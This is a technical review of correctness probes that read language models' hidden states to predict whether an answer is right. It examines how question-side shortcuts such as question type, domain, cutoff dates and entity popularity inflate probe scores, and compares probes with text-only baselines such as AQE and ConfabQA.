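# Shortcuts in correctness probes: testing whether a probe reads a language model's knowledge or features of the question and answer

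## What a correctness probe measures and how a high score can mislead

A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a language model's answer to a question is right. Its input is the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes the question or writes the answer. A working probe can flag likely errors, which researchers usually call hallucinations, with very little extra computation, since the model produces those numbers anyway. It is much less certain that a high score shows the model knows, in some sense, when it is wrong, though many researchers have taken it as evidence of this. A probe can score well by detecting that a question is hard or belongs to a type the model usually gets wrong, and anyone who reads the question could notice the same things.

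### The procedure

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, and this vector is the hidden state. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 2,048 numbers. Training classifiers on such vectors is older than correctness probing: Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to work from 2015 that looked for grammatical and semantic properties in word vectors. A correctness probe replaces the grammatical property with a grade. The usual steps are these:

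1. Take a set of questions with known answers, such as the trivia collection TriviaQA.
2. Have the model answer each question, and grade each answer right or wrong, either by comparing it with the known answer as a string or by asking a language model to judge.
3. Save the hidden state at a chosen layer and a chosen token.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the saved states and the grades. It learns one weight for each number in the hidden state, and its estimate that the answer is right is 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), where h is the hidden state, w the weights and b a constant.
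5. Score the probe on questions that played no part in the fitting.

Models differ in which questions they get right, so the same question set yields a different probing dataset for each model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of the full procedure in *Masked by Consensus*. They save the state of the question's last token at every fifth layer, fit a logistic regression, and rotate through ten splits of the data so that every question serves once as a test question. If a researcher tries every layer and reports the best score, that score will be slightly too high even when the states hold no signal. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) instead pick the layer on a separate validation set.

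Correctness probes are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly drawn correct answer a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ordering gets 1. Accuracy is harder to interpret, because if a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe that labels every answer correct is 90% accurate, even though its AUROC is 0.5. AUROC does not measure calibration, meaning whether answers that the probe rates at 70% are correct 70% of the time.

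### Before or after the answer

The choice of token in step 3 changes what the probe can measure. A pre-answer probe reads the hidden state after the question and before any answer token. A post-answer probe reads a state at or after the answer tokens. In the models this report covers, a hidden state depends only on the text up to its own token, so a pre-answer probe has no access to the answer. If the model answers the same question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, a pre-answer probe gives both answers the same score.

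Orgad and colleagues consider that a defect, and they measured how much reading from a later position can help. With Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, a probe at the end of the question reached an AUROC of 0.76. A probe on the tokens that carry the answer (such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut) reached 0.85. Reading later does not always help, since a probe at the last token of the whole response reached only 0.71.

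In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) prefer to probe before the answer, even though the probe is weaker without access to it. They argue that once the probe's input contains the answer, the task becomes more like reading comprehension, and it is hard to isolate what the model's own state contributes. The better position seems to depend on the goal. Someone who wants to catch errors should probably read the answer tokens. Someone who reads them to study self-knowledge must also rule out explanations based on the answer's wording, length and type, because the state now carries that information too. "Hallucination prediction" often means the pre-answer version and "hallucination detection" the post-answer one, though usage varies.

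### Early claims that models know

Three papers did most to establish the idea, and all three have the verb "know" in their titles.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before proposing any answer. For each question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. The largest model's P(IK) separated the TriviaQA questions it could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.864. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, so this was not a probe in the sense used here. A fine-tuned model may learn to compute something that its original hidden states did not contain.

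The main difficulty, which Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote, is that the model might be learning "how hard is this question in general?" They tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture but different training data. On questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. An estimate of general difficulty shared by both models could not produce this reversal, so P(IK) carried some information specific to each model. But the differences are small, at five to seven points, and Kadavath and colleagues concluded only that there was "some signal".

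Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell followed in 2023 with *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they fed true and false statements to two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and trained a small neural network on the hidden states to tell the true statements from the false ones. They trained on five topics and tested on a sixth, so that the network could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. Because the statements came from a prepared dataset, the classifier judged whether a given sentence was true rather than whether the model's own answer was correct. Later papers often cite work on these two tasks together.

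In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) switched to text the model had produced itself. Their pre-answer probe predicted poor responses with an average accuracy of 84.32% across 15 kinds of language task, and they presented the result as a form of self-awareness. Orgad and colleagues went further the same year, claiming that models encode much more about the truth of their answers than their behavior reveals. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some categories of question where the model showed no preference for the right answer. They limited their claim, however, because a probe trained on one dataset often did poorly on another.

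Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) replied directly in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, arguing that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or not. Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong but comes from a real and strong association between Obama and Chicago. Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's output changed. For Llama 3 8B, existing detection methods separated correct answers from errors that depended little on the subject with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93. For association-driven errors, like the Chicago one, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.69. Only about 16% of the errors in their Llama data were association-driven, so a single overall score would largely hide the methods' poor performance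 on them.

### How a predictor can score 0.80 and know nothing

Cheang and colleagues trace the probe's success to a process inside the model, but it may instead come from a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the correctness label in a dataset without reflecting whether the model knows the particular answer. For instance, if a dataset mixes yes/no questions with open-ended ones, the model will get many of the yes/no questions right by luck. A probe that has only learned to recognize yes/no questions will then seem to have learned something about the model's knowledge.

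A made-up case shows how far this can go. Take 1,000 questions. Half are of an easy type, which the model answers correctly 80% of the time, and half are of a hard type, which it answers correctly 20% of the time. That gives 500 correct answers (400 easy, 100 hard) and 500 incorrect ones (100 easy, 400 hard). Now take a predictor that sees only the type and gives every easy question the same high score and every hard question the same low score. AUROC compares each correct answer with each incorrect one, which makes 250,000 pairs:

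| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Pairs | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | hard | 160,000 | 0.64 | right order |
| easy | easy | 40,000 | 0.16 | tie |
| hard | hard | 40,000 | 0.16 | tie |
| hard | easy | 10,000 | 0.04 | wrong order |

The AUROC is 0.64 plus half of the 0.32 share of tied pairs, or 0.80. The predictor's accuracy is also 80%, against 50% for always guessing the same label. Yet it does no better than chance among the easy questions alone or among the hard questions alone. More generally, if the model answers one half of the questions correctly at rate p and the other half at rate 1 − p, where p is above one half, the type-only predictor's AUROC is p.

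A hidden state at the end of a question normally encodes the question's type. Logistic regression uses whatever predicts the label, so a probe trained on this dataset would use the type and score about 0.80, with no indication of where the score came from.

By the same arithmetic, a small margin over a shortcut can represent a real effect. Suppose a probe always ranks easy questions above hard ones and has an AUROC of v within each type. Its overall AUROC is 0.64 + 0.32v. If v rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a substantial gain in information about individual questions, the overall score rises only from 0.80 to 0.864.

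Real datasets are less tidy but have the same structure. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built a benchmark of 784 questions called ConfabQA. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62.2% of the questions about well-known facts, 33.3% of those about obscure facts, and 19.5% of those about events after its training data ended. A predictor that saw only a question's category would reach an AUROC of about 0.68 on these figures. Kazei notes that papers on correctness probes have reported accuracies of 80 to 90%, and that controls separating the hidden state's contribution from the prompt's remain rare. The reported accuracies alone can't show whether the published probes rely on shortcuts.

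### Four claims a probe might support

Authors use the phrase "the model knows when it is wrong" for several different findings. We can separate four claims, ordered from weakest to strongest, each with its own control.

1. The hidden state predicts correctness. The control is a test on new questions, together with a check that the probe fails when someone shuffles the labels.
2. The hidden state predicts correctness better than the text does. The control is a text-only baseline, a predictor that sees the words and never the model's hidden states, trained and tested on the same questions.
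3. The additional information is specific to this model. The control is a probe that predicts the same model's errors from a different model's hidden states.
4. The model itself uses the information. The control is an intervention that changes the hidden state and measures whether the model's behavior changes with it.

Many published probes can predict whether a model's answer is correct, which is enough for some purposes. A company that wants to send doubtful questions to a search engine doesn't need to know whether its probe detects the model's ignorance or the question's difficulty, as long as users keep asking the kinds of questions the probe was trained on.

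Evidence that hidden states add information beyond the text is mixed and varies by model. On ConfabQA, Kazei found that the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B improved accuracy by about 3 points or less over the strongest of four baselines that used features of the question. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 21 to 25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA, several times Qwen's margin on PopQA and about double it on TriviaQA. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states added about 0.05 AUROC to a baseline that combined question features with the model's own token probabilities.

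Privileged information is information in the tested model's states that nobody could recover from the text or from another model. Ashuach and colleagues looked for it by comparing probes on each model's own states with probes on other models' states. Across all questions, the model's own states gave little or no advantage. On factual questions where the two models differed in correctness, the advantage was about 5%. They found no advantage in mathematics.

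Even a high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov notes that in probing generally, the classifier is separate from the model and may rely on something that plays no part in the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the same caution. Changing the model's hidden states and measuring the effect on its behavior can give better evidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They calculated the difference between its average hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push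 toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence.

That is good evidence that Gemma's internal confidence affects its decision to answer. It does not validate any particular correctness probe, because Kumaran and colleagues derived their direction from confidence, using only questions that the model had answered correctly. Testing a probe would require steering the model's activations along the probe's own weights. Even a positive result would not show that the information is privileged, since a model could decline hard-looking questions using an estimate that any reader could make.

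## Shortcuts in the question and the text-only baseline that exposes them

In the made-up example above, a predictor that saw only whether a question was easy or hard scored 0.80. In real datasets, a question's wording often reveals how hard it is. Seo and colleagues looked for such clues in five sets of short factual questions used to test probes: ParaRel, Mintaka, HaluEval, HotpotQA and SimpleQuestions. They found several and suspect that more remain, because many are too subtle to notice by reading a dataset. A question-text baseline, which predicts correctness from the question alone, can measure the clues' combined effect without anyone having to list them.

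### What a question gives away

Yes/no questions are the clearest example of a shortcut in the question, because a model can guess many of the answers correctly. In Mintaka, a set of 20,000 trivia questions written by crowd workers, Llama-3-8B answered 72.8% of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 55.1% of questions whose answer is a named person, place or thing and 40.1% of questions that ask for a number. A classifier could predict much of this difference from the first word or two of the question, since yes/no questions tend to start with "Is" or "Did" and numerical ones with "How many".

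The subject of the question can matter even more. ParaRel covers 31 domains, many of them very narrow (one is people's field of work), and Llama-3-8B gets nearly everything right in some and nearly everything wrong in others. A probe that recognizes the domain will be right most of the time, but it will fail on the exceptions, which self-knowledge should identify. Seo and colleagues imagine a model that is weak in history but happens to know about Abraham Lincoln. A person in that position would notice that they know the answer, whereas a probe that relies on domain would give the Lincoln question the same low score as other history questions.

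Kazei found an extreme case while building the ConfabQA benchmark. Qwen3-1.7B answered none of the 26 sports questions in an early draft correctly. One of them asked who won baseball's World Series in 2009. Kazei dropped the sports domain because a probe can't learn to separate right answers from wrong ones when there are no right answers. In a mixed dataset, those questions would have made the words "World Series" a perfect predictor of error.

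Dates can provide a similar shortcut. A model usually fails on questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. It may also fail on questions whose answers keep changing, such as "How old is Barack Obama?" The year in a question is an easy clue to read. On ConfabQA, a classifier that used only simple features of the wording could tell with 95.2% accuracy whether a question concerned events before or after the cutoff. For some models, that is almost the same as predicting correctness. Llama 3.2 3B answered 80.7% of the older questions correctly and 0.2% of the newer ones. A probe on its hidden states predicted correctness with 94.3% accuracy, but a baseline without access to them reached 91.8%. That baseline combined simple features of the wording with Kazei's own labels for each question's subject and for whether it was well known, obscure or too recent.

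Difficulty is harder to define. Seo and colleagues discuss it as complexity and expect it to matter little within a single dataset, where questions tend to be about equally complex. This seems too optimistic, because a simply worded question can still be hard if few people have written about the answer, and a dataset can easily mix famous facts with obscure ones.

Incomplete answer keys create another kind of shortcut, because an answer marked wrong may be correct. ParaRel accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work. Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, but a model that answers "mathematics" is marked as hallucinating. Many other questions about people's fields of work will have the same problem, so a probe can predict the marks by recognizing that kind of question. Such a probe has learned a defect in the dataset, and its score would probably drop if somebody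 repaired the answer key. SimpleQuestions has worse examples, such as "What is a TV action show?", for which the expected answer is "Genji Tsushin Agedama". Mintaka's questions mostly avoid the problem by including enough details that only one answer fits, for instance by asking for a film's director and also naming the film school the director attended.

Seo and colleagues also object to tests that treat recognizing unanswerable questions as self-knowledge. One such test is SelfAware, a dataset that Zhangyue Yin and colleagues released in 2023, which mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no definite answer, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The label "unanswerable" is the same for a model with 1 billion parameters, a model with 70 billion and a human. Since the label doesn't depend on what the model knows, information about the model's knowledge can't help predict it,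 and the task is really reading comprehension. The objection seems right when people use such datasets as evidence about a model's view of its own knowledge. The datasets can still be used to test whether a model declines questions that nobody could answer.

### Building the baseline

A probe's margin over a question-text baseline depends heavily on which baseline researchers choose, because these baselines vary widely in strength. The weakest is the majority-class baseline, which always predicts the more common label and matters mainly for papers that report accuracy. On SimpleQuestions, for example, Seo and colleagues predicted Llama-3-8B's correctness from the question with 82.4% accuracy, only about two points better than always predicting "wrong", because the model failed on 80.2% of the questions.

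The next baseline to try is question length, which takes almost no compute. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, compared it with pre-answer probes on three question sets and five models. Length was a weak predictor, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60, but for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA it scored 0.595 and beat all three of their pre-answer probes, the best of which reached 0.588. For Qwen3.5-9B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the best probe scored 0.857 and length only 0.520, so that probe clearly detects something other than length.

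Length can be more informative in other kinds of task. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming problem would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.657, while a pre-answer probe reached 0.881. The study also tried to remove length from the hidden states by fitting a regression that predicts each of the state's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, then training the probe on the residuals. This removes only the linear effect of length and does not control for topic or format.

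Word counts capture a good deal of topic and format. The usual method is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It represents a question as a long list of numbers, one for each word in the dataset's vocabulary. In its basic form, the number for a word is

tf × log(N / df),

where tf is how often the word occurs in the question, N is the number of questions and df is the number of questions that contain the word. In a set of 1,000 questions, a word that appears in 900 of them gets a weight of about 0.1 and a word that appears in 10 gets about 4.6, so distinctive words count for much more. A logistic regression then learns which words go with correct answers. Kazei's version also counts pairs of adjacent words and ignores any word or pair that occurs in only one question. The baseline can thus learn that questions with "Academy Award" usually go wrong, but it learns nothing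 from a name that appears once.

Some clues don't depend on particular words, and a researcher can supply them directly. Kazei uses the number of characters, words, capitalized words, digits and commas, as well as whether the question contains a year, which year it is, and whether the question ends with a question mark. Researchers can also add labels a human reader could assign, such as subject or expected difficulty.

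The baseline can also use a sentence embedding. A separate model turns the whole question into a fixed-length vector, and a classifier predicts correctness from that vector. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the baseline can treat "Who directed" and "Who was the director of" as nearly the same. Seo and colleagues use a small embedding model, while *No Answer Needed* (2025) uses a much larger one from OpenAI, which produces vectors of 3,072 numbers.

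More sophisticated text-only baselines don't always predict correctness better. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, from the text of the questions. They combined four ways of representing the text, from short word sequences to OpenAI embeddings, with three classifiers. No representation was consistently best. Most of the 492 combinations of model, representation and classifier were close to chance, and only a few came near an AUROC of 0.7. Fine-tuned small language models did no better. Question format is one of the strongest clues, and all MMLU-Pro questions have the same format, so the low baseline is not very surprising. The result still shows that wording doesn't always predict correctness, so researchers have to measure the baseline for each dataset and model.

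The baseline also has to use the same training and test questions as the probe, the same labels and a similar amount of tuning. Small datasets put TF-IDF at a particular disadvantage, because it must learn weights for many words from perhaps a few hundred questions. If a dataset generates questions from templates, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?", all questions from one template should go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise both the probe and the baseline can do well by memorizing how the model did on nearly identical questions.

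### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Seo and colleagues turned the embedding baseline into a measurement that they call the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. They pass each question through SBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and train a small neural network to predict from the resulting vector whether Llama-3-8B answered correctly. The AQE is the score of that network on test questions. They then train a second network of the same design on Llama's own hidden states, and subtract:

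model-side contribution ≈ score from hidden states − AQE.

They present this as a marginal contribution, a quantity from Shapley analysis, which divides the credit for a result among its inputs. AUROC differences don't add up this way, so the remainder only roughly indicates self-knowledge and can't be read as a percentage of it.

The encoder did well for a model with no access to Llama. Its AUROC was 0.826 on ParaRel and between 0.667 and 0.701 on Mintaka, HaluEval, HotpotQA and SimpleQuestions. It reached 0.694 on Explain, which Seo and colleagues built by asking for explanations of about 15,000 people, places and things. They then made harder versions of four datasets, some by removing the question types that are easiest to guess or recognize and others by testing on domains absent from the training data. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with differences computed from the unrounded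 scores.

| Dataset | Encoder (AQE) | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, no yes/no or numerical questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 |
| Mintaka, same, new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
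| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

ParaRel shows most clearly what the method can reveal. The probe's AUROC is high, at 0.888, but the encoder reaches 0.826, so only the difference of 0.062 might come from Llama's own knowledge. When the test questions come from new domains, the encoder falls almost to chance and the probe falls to 0.703. The difference between them roughly doubles, to 0.128. Most of the original score therefore depended on domain, but the probe also detects something that the encoder misses.

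Seo and colleagues interpret the larger difference as a sign that the probe draws more on the model's own information once the shortcuts are gone. This can hardly be right for ParaRel, because by their description they change only the test questions and keep the same trained probe. A simpler explanation is that when a shortcut already scores high, the probe has little room to score higher. In the earlier example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 within each type of question gained only 0.064 over a shortcut that already scored 0.80. The ParaRel figures look very similar. The difference barely changes on Mintaka, however, and shrinks by more than half on Explain. Seo and colleagues take the drop on Explain as evidence that hidden-state probes generalize poorly when answers are long.

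Several of the published differences don't match the paper's own tables, so they are worth recomputing before quoting. For Mintaka, the paper reports 0.085, but the scores give 0.104. Subtracting 0.6855, which the paper lists elsewhere as an accuracy on HaluEval, produces the reported figure. For HotpotQA, the paper reports 0.122 instead of 0.104, apparently because one table lists HaluEval's AQE under HotpotQA's name. For Llama-3-70B on ParaRel, it reports 0.029 instead of 0.039. These errors don't change the general conclusion, but the Mintaka error is large enough to affect a comparison between datasets.

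A much simpler signal outperformed the probe in several of the harder tests. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word, then averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel, this confidence score had an AUROC of 0.692, far below the probe's 0.888. On new domains, it reached 0.731 and the probe 0.703. It also beat the probe on the hardest version of Mintaka, by 0.755 to 0.728, but did worse on Explain. They argue that a single number can encode little about a question's domain, so it must mostly reflect the model rather than the question. This plausibly explains why the score transfers, but the question affects confidence too. For instance, a yes/no question has only two likely first words, which will tend to raise their probabilities whether or not the model knows the answer.

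The subtraction also assumes that the encoder captures all the public information in a question, meaning everything any reader could use, and that the encoder has no relevant knowledge of its own.

The encoder probably misses some public information, which would make the AQE too low and give the model too much credit. Llama-3-8B has about 350 times as many parameters as the encoder, and Seo and colleagues claim only that SBERT can match it on simple targets such as a question's domain. A stronger reader might detect that a question requires two steps of reasoning, or that the film it mentions is obscure. Ashuach and colleagues found that, across all questions, other language models' hidden states predict a model's errors about as well as its own do, which suggests that a lot of useful information is available to other sufficiently capable models. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped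 Language Models*, hidden states gained only 0.014 AUROC over a TF-IDF reader of the same tokens after accounting for difficulty, and the interval around that figure included zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro show that stronger readers don't help everywhere.

The encoder may also know more than Seo and colleagues assume. They argue that such a small model can hold very little factual knowledge, and that whatever it holds will be unrelated to what Llama knows. They identify the encoder only as SBERT, but its size matches that of *all MiniLM L6 v2*, a popular encoder in the same family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face lists TriviaQA, Natural Questions and another large set of question-answer pairs among that model's training data. If Seo and colleagues used it, their encoder could have learned which names and topics come up often, and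 Llama is more likely to know about those too.

This would push the estimate the other way, making the AQE too high as a measure of question type and domain. It matters less for testing whether a model has privileged information, because anything a 22.7-million-parameter encoder can work out from the question is also available to an outsider. For that purpose, the AQE is best treated as a lower bound on how much of the probe's score requires no access to the model.

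### ConfabQA

Kazei instead designed a dataset, ConfabQA, in which one of the strongest shortcuts would fail. Many tests combine well-known older facts with events after the model's cutoff. The model gets most of the older facts right and most of the recent events wrong, so "recent" and "wrong" become nearly the same label, and a correctness probe may only be detecting dates. ConfabQA adds obscure older facts, which were probably in the training data but which a small model is likely to get wrong. For example, when asked who won the Best Actor Oscar in 1968, Qwen3-1.7B confidently gives another name instead of Rod Steiger.

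The benchmark has 143 well-known questions, 153 obscure ones and 488 about events after the cutoff, spread over science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B gets 47.3% of the well-known and obscure questions right. Those questions all predate the cutoff, so the cutoff can't explain why the model gets some right and others wrong.

Other shortcuts remain, however. The model answers 77.1% of the older history questions correctly but only 26.8% of the older cinema questions. In science it does better on the supposedly unseen questions than on the older ones (42.0% against 28.7%), apparently because its later training included some recent news about technology companies. A predictor that used only a question's subject and whether it fell before or after the cutoff would give every older history question the same score. It would still reach an AUROC of about 0.78, calculated from Kazei's counts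 by ranking the eight combinations of subject and period by how often the model answers correctly.

Kazei compares a pre-answer probe with four baselines that don't use the hidden states: TF-IDF, the engineered features listed above, those features plus the subject, and those features plus the subject and the category (well-known, obscure or after the cutoff). The person who built the dataset assigned the category, so it adds a human judgment of difficulty that may not be evident from the wording. The results for Qwen3-1.7B are accuracies in percent, and the margin is the probe's accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline.

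| Questions | Majority | TF-IDF | Features | + subject | + category | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Before the cutoff | 52.7 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Obscure only | 66.7 | 75.2 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 80.5 | −2.5 |

On the older questions, the probe beats the majority-class baseline by 32 points, but it beats TF-IDF by only 5 and the strongest baseline by only 3. On the obscure questions, a few numbers such as the question's length and the year it mentions predict Qwen's errors slightly better than its hidden states do.

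These margins are small compared with the noise, since the probe's accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points from one part of the data to another. Kazei therefore repeated the comparison on 30 random subsets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On all questions, the margin averaged 4.3 points and was positive in every subset. On the older questions and the obscure ones, it averaged about 1 point and was negative in some subsets. In a separate check with shuffled labels, which leave no real signal to find, choosing the best layer still produced an average lead of 0.6 points. Qwen's hidden states probably do add a little on the full benchmark, but there is no good evidence that they add anything once the effect of the cutoff is removed. The size of the margin also depends on how the answers are graded. When a second model regraded them using web searches, the probe's margin over TF-IDF rose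 from 6.0 to 9.8 points.

The results were different for Llama 3.2 3B on two other question sets, TriviaQA and PopQA, which turns facts from the database Wikidata into questions. On balanced subsets, Llama's probe beat the strongest text baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Model size doesn't seem to be the reason, because the margin on PopQA was only 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model. That comparison also used about as many questions as Llama's, so a shortage of training data for the text baseline can't explain the gap. Kazei suspects the cause is Llama's later training, in which Meta taught its models to refuse questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Nobody has tested this by changing only the training of a single model.

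Kazei concludes that Llama's hidden states contain much more information about correctness than Qwen's, and that Llama's weaker text baseline doesn't explain the difference. On PopQA, though, the baselines seem to explain most of it. With refusals removed, the two probes are almost equally accurate, at 82.4% for Llama and 79.2% for Qwen, while the text baselines are 14 points apart, at 61.6% and 75.9%. Qwen's errors are easier to predict from the question. Llama's probe still beats its text baseline by about 21 points. Qwen's margin is small, but a small margin can occur even when hidden states are quite informative, if the question reveals most of the same information.

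Llama's signal also carried over from one dataset to another. Kazei trained a probe on each of ConfabQA, PopQA and TriviaQA and tested it on the other two without any adjustment. Llama's probes beat the majority class by 18.9 points on average within a dataset and by 15.2 points across datasets, keeping 81% of their lead. Across datasets, probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B did worse on average than always guessing the more common label in the new dataset. The 81% applies only to the lead over the majority class, so we can't infer that four fifths of the 21 to 25 point lead over the text baseline would also carry over.

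Even those 21 to 25 points are best treated as an upper estimate of what Llama's states add. Kazei describes the text baselines as a probable lower bound on what a general text classifier could extract, and none of them uses a sentence embedding. They also include no measure of how famous a question's subject is, and TF-IDF can't supply one here because it ignores names that occur only once. This could matter a lot on PopQA, where Kazei drew equal numbers of questions from five bands of popularity, from very obscure to very famous answers. If Llama knows more about famous things and its hidden states encode how familiar a name is, a probe could beat all four baselines without detecting whether Llama knows the particular fact.

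## Entity popularity and the feeling of familiarity

Language models answer questions about famous people and places correctly more often than questions about obscure ones. To study this pattern, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) created PopQA, the dataset on which Llama's probe had its largest lead over the text. As they explain in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, older question sets mostly cover well-known subjects, so they drew facts at random from Wikidata. This gave them about 14,000 questions on 16 relations, such as who directed a film or what someone does for a living.

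GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. Models with 6 and 20 billion parameters answered 15% and 16% of those 4,000 correctly, so greater size helped mostly with popular subjects. The correlation between a correct answer and the logarithm of the subject's popularity was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The correlation disappeared for questions about which country something is in, apparently because models can often guess the country from a name.

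Mallen and colleagues concluded that the question alone can help predict whether a model has memorized a fact. They used this to build a system that consults Wikipedia only when the subject's popularity falls below a threshold. A probe could learn much the same rule, and its score would then reflect the subject's popularity, which anyone could estimate from Wikipedia's traffic figures.

### Why fame helps

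Differences in storage seem to explain only a small part of why recent models recall facts about famous subjects better than facts about obscure ones. The usual explanation is that models see famous subjects more often in training and so store more facts about them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the article, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Popular and rare facts differed by only a few points in storage, but often by more than 25 points in recall. The storage figures could be a little high, because the passage may sometimes help a model guess.

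This complicates what a probe's label means, since a model that answers wrongly may still have the fact. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar for vocabulary in *Knowing Without Naming*. They gave six models definitions and looked at the English words that a model failed to produce in any of 21 attempts. Where a multiple-choice test gave a clear result, the models recognized about 11 of these words for every one they didn't. Several signals computed from the models separated failures from successes, two of them before any output, but none reliably showed whether a model would recognize a word it had failed to name. The signals seem to track whether retrieval will succeed much more than what the model has stored.

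Popularity still matters for strong models, but it may affect how many facts they state more than how accurate those facts are. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.24 for the least popular entities to 0.39 for the most popular, while its precision stayed between 0.75 and 0.79. If this pattern holds generally, popularity will be a weaker shortcut for probes of models that leave out facts they can't recall.

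### Measuring popularity

Mallen and colleagues used a subject's monthly Wikipedia page views to measure its popularity. Counting mentions in the training text would be more direct, but matching names to entities across billions of words takes a great deal of computation, and OpenAI never released GPT-3's training data. Page views measure readers' interest, which can differ from the amount of text about a subject, but they are a reasonable proxy. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the average log-probability that each of 22 models assigned to the tokens of an entity's name. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85.

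Another measure is the number of sitelinks, roughly the number of Wikipedia language editions that have an article on the entity. Researchers also count co-occurrences, the documents that mention both the subject and a particular answer. Page views and sitelinks for the subject are available before the model answers and are the same for every question about that subject. The co-occurrence count for the model's answer depends on what that answer is, so it is available only afterwards.

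### Familiarity signals in hidden states

A probe doesn't need the page views, because hidden states carry a related signal. Ji and colleagues tested whether the hidden states of Llama 2 7B show if the model had seen a news story in training. They treated BBC headlines from 2020 as seen and those from 2024 as unseen, and a classifier on the hidden states told them apart with about 80% accuracy. They matched the two groups for length and general meaning, but the 2024 headlines still mention new people and events, so a classifier that reads only the text might also do well. A model that has seen a story can also still answer questions about it incorrectly.

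In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signal with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, including the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

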